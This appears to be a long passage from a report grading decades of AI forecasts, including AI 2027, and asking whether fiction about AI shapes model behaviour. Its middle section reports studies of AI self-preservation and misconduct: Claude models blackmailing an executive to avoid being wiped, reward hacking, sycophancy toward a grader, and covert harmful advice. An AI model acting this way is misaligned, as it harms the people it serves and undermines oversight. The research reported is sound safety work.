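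Compliance with a ban on advanced AI is easier to check than Vinge or de Garis had reason to expect. De Garis thought a ban would be very hard to enforce if someone could build an artilect in a basement. But training the most advanced models in 2026 takes warehouses full of chips from special factories, and large power lines to run them. Checking may get harder. If a project needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms keep cutting the computing it needs to a third every year, it will need only about 400 of the same chips in five years, and a ban that only limited large data centres would miss it.

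### The United States and China

In 2001 de Garis predicted half a century of growing rivalry between the United States and China. He argued that neither country's defence minister could let the other country develop smarter robot soldiers, so both would support AI research whatever the public thought. In 2008 he added that China would overtake the United States as the century's dominant power, and that Cosmism would become entrenched in both defence departments.

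The rivalry is real and has encouraged both countries to build. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It also reported that China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Both countries' controls target what foreigners can obtain, and neither government limits how intelligent its own country's machines may become. Vinge considered laws against building such machines, but not laws meant to preserve a country's lead.

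De Garis was wrong about how the military would get its AI. He expected defence research to come first and spill over into business, as he thought it had for more than a century. Instead, companies built the leading models for ordinary customers and then sold them to the armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. De Garis expected the military to be an entrenched Cosmist institution, which does not quite describe a ministry that depends on a supplier with its own rules.

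Rivalry between the United States and China has not prevented every agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country, since neither wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, and it does not limit the development of more capable AI.

### Joy's proposal

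In his Wired essay (2000), Joy argued that the only realistic answer was "relinquishment", which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than a ban on products. It could also address the problem of better algorithms, because researchers would stop looking for them, but it would greatly restrict scientific freedom.

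He first rejected two other ideas. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system of tiny machines to protect nature, could be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, because they would be hard to invent but easy for others to copy, and an international treaty followed in 1972. Joy called this a "shining example". It is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Vinge could fairly say that a rival had gone ahead. But the programme never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, and the treaty survived. Giving up a technology can therefore work despite cheating if cheating brings little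 reward, but secretly developing advanced AI would probably bring a much larger one.

Joy saw much of this difficulty. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work, and that these technologies had far more commercial uses than nuclear weapons. Inspectors would need to look inside computer networks as well as buildings, and companies would resist giving up their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like a doctor's oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. In AI, the two kinds of work are very hard to tell apart because a company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model and serve ordinary customers.

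The journalist Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet" for breaking with an industry known for its optimism. Other technologists criticized him. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

Relinquishment was a proposal, so it can't be scored as a forecast, and nobody has adopted it for AI. Joy correctly predicted that companies rather than government laboratories would develop these technologies, and that competition for profit could drive a race without a war. But he was wrong that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". AI companies have talked about the danger of their own products for years and still attracted customers and investors.

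### What they left out

Copyright is the clearest omission. These writers did not expect machines to learn mainly from human writing, so they had no reason to ask who owned it. Joy mentioned intellectual property only because inspectors might expose companies' secrets. By 2026 authors, artists and newspapers were among the AI industry's most determined opponents. The Rio Times reported that Anthropic had settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In June 2025 two California judges found that particular AI companies had made fair use of books, but in September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a company that had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The predicted split between Cosmists and Terrans does not cover these disputes well, since a novelist suing an AI company may only want to be paid.

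De Garis assumed energy would not be a problem, because he expected "reversible" computers that would give off no heat. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would more than double their use by 2030. The national share is small, but a single site can need as much power as a city, so the burden falls on particular places. According to Gizchina, more than 500 local governments in the United States have adopted restrictive measures. These measures have obstructed the building of AI more than any argument about the fate of the species.

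De Garis imagined babysitting robots and teaching machines, and wrongly predicted that companies would test household machines very thoroughly because they had too much to lose. The effects of machines on children became a political issue before machines were nearly as intelligent as people. In 2024 and 2025 American parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide. That month two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

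These writers also said little about who would control the companies. De Garis expected some of the world's richest and most powerful people to be Cosmists, but he was interested in their willingness to sacrifice humanity rather than their power over customers, workers and governments. Joy worried about "global capitalism" mainly because competition would make dangerous research hard to stop. Concentrated ownership is a different problem, because a few people could keep control even if the machines worked perfectly. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to its seven founders, would carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors, whom a separate trust chooses. This arrangement would leave public shareholders with almost no say.

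## Did these writings shape the AI that was later built?

These writings shaped later AI to some degree. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic read some of the writers, and DeepMind met its first investor through a conference that two of the writers had helped to start. The writings' effect on how AI systems behave is harder to establish, although language models learn partly from text about dangerous machines.

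A forecast that helps to bring about its own outcome is weaker evidence of foresight. If an insightful forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time and a guesser 20 per cent, a correct forecast favours insight by four to one. If readers then act on the forecasts and bring about 40 per cent of the predicted outcomes that would not otherwise have happened, the insightful forecaster is right 88 per cent of the time and the guesser 52 per cent, so the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but the documented links between the writings and later AI work give some idea of which forecasts should count for less as evidence of foresight.

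### Founders and funders

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described the most direct influence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001 convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He concluded from this that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2028, and he has kept roughly that date ever since. Citing Legg's date as independent support for Kurzweil's 2029 therefore partly counts the same argument twice.

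Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. That summer Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel had started in 2006. Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce him to the founders. Hassabis says he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about the balance between bishops and knights in chess, and that Thiel invited him back to present the company. This account rests on the memory of people who have told it many times. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, says his fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, though he is often named as one of the original investors.

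Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before helping found OpenAI in December 2015. The book falls outside the period this report covers, but it develops arguments from Bostrom's earlier papers. In a May 2015 email to Musk that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a remark The Spectator repeats. The post was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was a disaster, and Altman did not explain how the decision had depended on Yudkowsky.

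Anthropic's connection to these writings is largely financial. Tallinn, who has said that Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him that AI was dangerous, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has recalled reading Kurzweil as a student but has kept some distance from this kind of writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with his future co-founder Chris Olah and others, cited Bostrom's extreme scenarios and argued that people could discuss accidents productively without them. Hassabis uses the older vocabulary more readily. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him predicting that in ten years we will realise we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

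It is much harder to say what would have happened without these writers. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that worry about AI catastrophe helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up the technology. Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, repeated the suggestion without endorsing it. But Hinton was training neural networks before most of the futurist books appeared, and Google started its own neural network group in 2011. In 2017, Google researchers working mainly on translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Large language models would probably have arrived anyway, though perhaps a few years later and from companies that talked less about extinction.

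### Can stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from text that includes novels, film plots and essays about machines turning on their makers. If a model learns from these texts how an AI is expected to behave, their warnings could help produce the behaviour they describe.

Anthropic has blamed a well-known failure of its Claude models on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). In one of its test scenarios, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and also finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude models often threatened to expose him.

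*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that stories about AI can affect how a model behaves. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat in which the model used no tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. It behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. They then trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and invented documents about Claude's guiding principles. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

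But the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, so they did not test whether science fiction had caused the problem. They also trained Claude on conversations in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma. These conversations were not stories about AI, yet training on them worked at least as well on the same family of tests, reducing misconduct to about zero. Either kind of training might suppress blackmail regardless of what caused it.

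Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, based on the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, an AI must decide whether to design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve its own, a simple version of Omohundro's third step.

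| Text about AI | Bad choices, on questions the synthetic documents covered | Bad choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The bad examples added six percentage points on the questions they covered and nothing on the rest. Each question had two options, so the results of 45 and 51 per cent are both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the original training text, including much that was neutral about AI, so the fall from 45 to 31 per cent cannot be attributed specifically to removing text about evil machines. Each model was also trained only once.

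Differences remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one whose training included text about good AIs. The model trained with text about bad AIs throughout also did better than the ordinary one. Bad examples did lasting harm only in some other setups, in which the researchers added them late.

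A larger model showed much weaker effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, either all good or all bad, and then training it to reason. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the differences were in the expected direction but smaller. On more realistic conversations, models trained on either set of documents generally behaved as well as a model trained on neither, or better. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that training on either set may make misbehaviour a more prominent subject to a model, which then learns good conduct more easily. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, so its released models could differ.

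### How easily later training overrides the text

Researchers had seen earlier that description alone could change behaviour. In a preliminary experiment from January 2025, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on its tasks but contained no examples of cheating. The model cheated more or less depending on the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical later training if they had first been trained on different accounts of how they were supposed to behave.

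These effects can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model on a large collection of documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, and then on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, that figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on invented documents did not prevent broader misalignment in a model that learned to cheat.

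Stories about people can also shape how an AI behaves. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts slipping harmful advice into friendly answers. The trained model did the same to 16 per cent of users who insulted it and never to polite ones. A model trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9 per cent of the time when insulted.

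The same researchers found that a model more readily copies characters that resemble an AI assistant. Given stories in which helpful people had one odd habit and dismissive people had another, it mostly picked up the helpful people's habit. If this holds for fiction in general, HAL 9000, the soft-spoken computer in *2001*, should be a worse influence on models than the Terminator. Even if every story about robots were removed, a model could still learn from stories about resentful human servants.

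The essays of Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky make up a tiny share of any model's training text, and none of these experiments tests their effect separately. Any influence the essays have through training text would have to come from the films, blog posts and safety papers that repeat their ideas.

### Is the AI debate inherited science fiction?

Some critics think the more important influence has been on people. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan traces talk of superintelligence from Asimov and HAL through Good and Yudkowsky to Bostrom, who he says "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse". He argues that the prophecy fulfils itself because investors fund whatever seems about to arrive, researchers follow the funding, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. He also argues that governments draft rules for hypothetical systems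 while neglecting warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already dictates, and the poorly paid people who look at violent images so that software can learn to filter them.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) adds that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers and can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024 and excluded preprints and company reports, where much technical safety research appears, so the review covers only part of the field.

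The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a different version of the institutional argument in The Economist in 2023. AI researchers had been comparing language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among such monsters for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal systems that condense more information than any one person could handle and can crush people without malice. Shalizi had written in 2010 that the singularity had already happened, in the form of the industrial revolution. On this view, researchers should study how language models will change the balance of power among existing institutions. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence left that subject out because it excluded companies.

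The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, but the novel had no effect on how uranium behaves. Still, a belief deserves less weight when people hold it only because the story is familiar. Novelists need conflict, so fiction will overstate how often machines rebel. An argument such as Omohundro's, however, can be checked step by step. Grba objects that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Omohundro's argument does not depend on such a purpose, because his chess robot gathers resources only to help it play chess.

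O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract theorising clarified questions of control. He is less fair in calling it "utterly disconnected" from how AI developed, given who read it and what AI agents did in 2026. His claim that the predicted date for human-level AI keeps moving later is right about Good but wrong about Vinge and Kurzweil, who did not change their dates.

The reply about origins does not answer his complaint about attention, because a real danger can still draw attention away from others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That counts against the idea that the public is distracted. It is weak evidence about research budgets or ministers'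 schedules, where money and time spent on one problem are not available for another.

### Which successes could be self-fulfilling?

| Prediction | Could the writing have helped to cause it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI around 2030, if it arrives | Yes, in part | Readers founded and funded leading companies |
| Rivals race because each expects the others to | Yes, in part | Altman gave this reason for starting OpenAI |
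| Superintelligence becomes an ordinary topic | Yes, largely | Talking about the idea is what spreads it |
| AI protects itself in tests | Possibly | Models have read that it will |
| Cheap computing reaches Moravec's level | Hardly | Chipmakers had other customers and other targets |
| Reasoning comes before dexterity | Hardly | Companies tried to build dexterous robots too |
| Systems pursue a stand-in for the real goal | Not in general | Systems that cannot read do it |

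The hardware trend behind Moravec's forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the chip industry used Moore's law as a planning target for decades, but Moravec played no part in that. His prediction that robot hands would be hard also didn't cause AI companies to put off working on them. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019 and closed its robotics team soon afterwards, partly for lack of data.

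Yudkowsky's argument about stand-ins deserves the clearest credit, because the problem it describes has appeared in a program that was never trained on writing about AI. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets while it crashed and caught fire, and it outscored human players by about 20 per cent without finishing the race. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader had been trained on plenty of writing about AI, but the tendency grew sharply during reinforcement learning, after they had learned from most of that text, so stories alone cannot easily explain the growth.

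It is unclear whether these writings shaped self-preservation in AI models. Omohundro expected self-preservation to follow from almost any goal, so a model that blackmails Kyle may be reasoning from its goal, or it may be imitating a character. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by filtering stories and arguments about self-protecting machines out of a capable model's training text, giving the model long-term goals, and seeing whether it still resists being switched off. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was too small to act as an agent, so their study could not test this.

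## What does the record imply for AI scenarios written today?

Forecasters still write detailed stories about advanced AI, but many now cover a few years instead of several decades, and some forecasters grade their own predictions in public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. By late 2026, most of the scenario's technical predictions were running somewhat late, one of its main political predictions had failed, and its most dramatic events were still in the future.

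### A forerunner from 2021

The lead author, Kokotajlo, had tried something similar more than a year before ChatGPT. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn. He complained that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, so he started from the present and asked what would plausibly come next.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected engineers to turn existing text-prediction models into chatbots, then let the models write notes to themselves before answering, and then have several copies divide up a task and check one another's work. AI companies took roughly these steps in this order. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been lucky to get so close to the exact years.

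*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored the scenario's first three years with the method that Arb had used on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The published version has 8 and 6 in the bottom row, which is an adding error.)

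The scorer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Leaving out the ambiguous cases, as Karnofsky did, Kokotajlo was right 73 per cent of the time and Asimov 44 per cent. But Asimov was predicting about 36 years ahead on average, and the share of predictions Kokotajlo got fully right fell quickly even over three years.

His technical claims seemed to do better than his claims about society. He predicted that AI companies' revenue would cover their training costs by 2023, and that the United States and China would fight over chips, though he put that fight two years too late. He also expected AI propaganda to become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technologies, but told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but of the seven that opened between 2022 and 2024,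 only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

He also made a mistake by ignoring costs. He imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, since engineers already knew how to train game-playing AI. But processing a game's images turned out to be very expensive, and the feature would have earned little. He might have seen this in 2021 with a few minutes of arithmetic.

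### How AI 2027 differs from the older texts

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a possible future, and on comments from more than 100 people. A second, more hopeful ending, which starts from roughly the same premises, was added later.

Kurzweil used words such as "commonly" in his predictions, and readers could argue over what they meant. Kokotajlo and colleagues often predicted a test score, a company's revenue or an amount of computing power for a particular date. Readers can check these predictions against published figures within months, with much less room for generous interpretation.

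*AI 2027* was also explicit about its uncertainty, though many readers missed this. It named 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI but gave a higher total probability to later years. Both can be true because if 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and each later year has a smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year, yet there is an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI does not arrive that year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In November 2025 a note was added to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings.

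Writing forwards can make a story run too fast. Suppose each step has a 40 per cent chance of taking one month, a 30 per cent chance of taking two months, and a 30 per cent chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely length, one month, gets through ten steps in ten months. But the average total is 19 months, and the chance of finishing in ten is about one in 10,000.

### How the authors graded it

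Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a step they had expected to take 24 months would take about 37.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That year begins 21 months after the scenario came out and ends 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached the same dates, then moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

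| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
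| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The last revenue comparison comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The best SWE-bench score was 72 per cent at the time of the prediction, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

The grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

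The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. According to the notes to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories, because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing goes into it.

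A low score can also mean that the forecasters misjudged the starting point. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that AI's help with research scored only 17 per cent mostly because of a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. For example, a forecaster might think AI speeds up research by 20 per cent today and predict 40 per cent in a year. If the true figures are 5 and 22 per cent, the speed-up has more than quadrupled, but it is only 2 points above the forecaster's starting figure, compared with the 20-point rise predicted. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has said that this measure "arguably" grades it too harshly.

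In July the group raised its overall estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The August range isn't fully comparable with the February figure, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no change.

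### The November update

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one important measure had moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Using METR's report on Anthropic, they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

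Their forecasts had already changed several times during the year, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later updates record.

| Date in 2026 | Compared with AI 2027 | Forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the pace | Kokotajlo: even odds of fully automated coding by 2029 |
| April | No new grade | Kokotajlo: even odds of it by mid-2028 |
| August | 70 to 90% of the pace | Kokotajlo: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
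| November | AI's speed-up of progress five months ahead | All the forecasters: a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

They use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

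In August, AI's help with research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Some of the reversal may reflect real progress in the autumn, but much of it probably came from outsiders learning what had been happening inside one company. A scenario's grade is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and the most important ones here are mostly private.

The economist Tadepalli's first objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that METR studied only research on AI. Even if AI takes over that research, building a system that beats experts in every field might still require data that has to be collected slowly outside the laboratory. METR's report gives people who already expected that obstacle no reason to stop expecting it.

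Tadepalli also doubted staff reports of enormous gains in their own productivity. In the model he uses, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to have its latest models instead of an older one, the typical answer was about 40 per cent of the team's staff, which he calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and the full gain is probably larger than 1.3 times because OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI.

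Another criticism is that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmarks implied that the best models in September could complete tasks that take a person almost 27 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The central estimate from OpenAI's internal work was 133 times lower, or about 12 minutes. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, which are less messy than real research.

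Naam acknowledges that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some tasks in the internal data may have been impossible. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to dismiss. A scenario can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be badly wrong about what the benchmark is supposed to represent.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Moravec in the 1970s and the young Yudkowsky expected AI far too soon. Todd compared recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had instead expected AI to improve too slowly. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

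The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date. A median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so the researchers had not ruled this out, but they evidently thought it very unlikely within two years.

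Todd underestimated AI progress in his own forecasts as well. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

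Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Some forecasts were too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the typical respondent expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81 per cent. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

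Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes them look too slow. If AI reaches a score of 50 per cent in July, a scorer can already mark a December forecast of 50 per cent as too cautious, but has to wait until December to mark a forecast of 99 per cent as too bold. Todd scored several end-of-year forecasts in October, so his comparison probably exaggerates the pattern, although early scoring doesn't explain misses as large as the one in mathematics.

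The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), where Cotra publishes her work, shows how a forecaster can make such scoring fairer. In January it listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of doing each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August AI had clearly done two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done two more, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

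Even these forecasts had a wording problem. The author had asked whether AI could write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had found proofs that seemed important enough, but several readers doubted that it could explain them well enough for publication.

### What long stories are good for

A story with ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of coming true in full. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was impressive by the standards of the field, but an outside scorer found only 19 of 35 predictions fully right.

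The calculation changes if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI research goes quickly. If it does, each of the ten steps has a 98 per cent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has 8 per cent. Every step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is now 65 per cent. Many of the technical steps in *AI 2027* are linked in this way. Whether China's government merges its AI projects depends much more on decisions in Beijing, so technical success is weaker evidence that it will happen.

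Readers tend to find detailed stories more believable, even though a story cannot be likelier than any of its parts. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high.

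Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a single prediction, and he sees scenarios as a supplement to ordinary forecasting. He told Collier that writing one out sometimes shows that an outcome makes less sense than it seemed, because the writer can't fix the plot holes. It can also raise questions that nobody has asked. While writing about chatbots in 2021, for example, he had to decide what they would say about their own feelings. He predicted that companies would first train them to deny having any, but that this would not last. Companies have since tried several approaches.

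A story can therefore be useful even if it is improbable. In the scenario, the leading company secures its systems against organised criminals by mid-2026. Its authors judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard. A company that noticed this gap because of the scenario would benefit from closing it whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

Some scenarios are not meant as forecasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group cites when it argues for an international agreement on AI. The fair test of such a proposal is whether it would work if governments tried it.

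### Do lessons from twenty-year forecasts apply to two-year ones?

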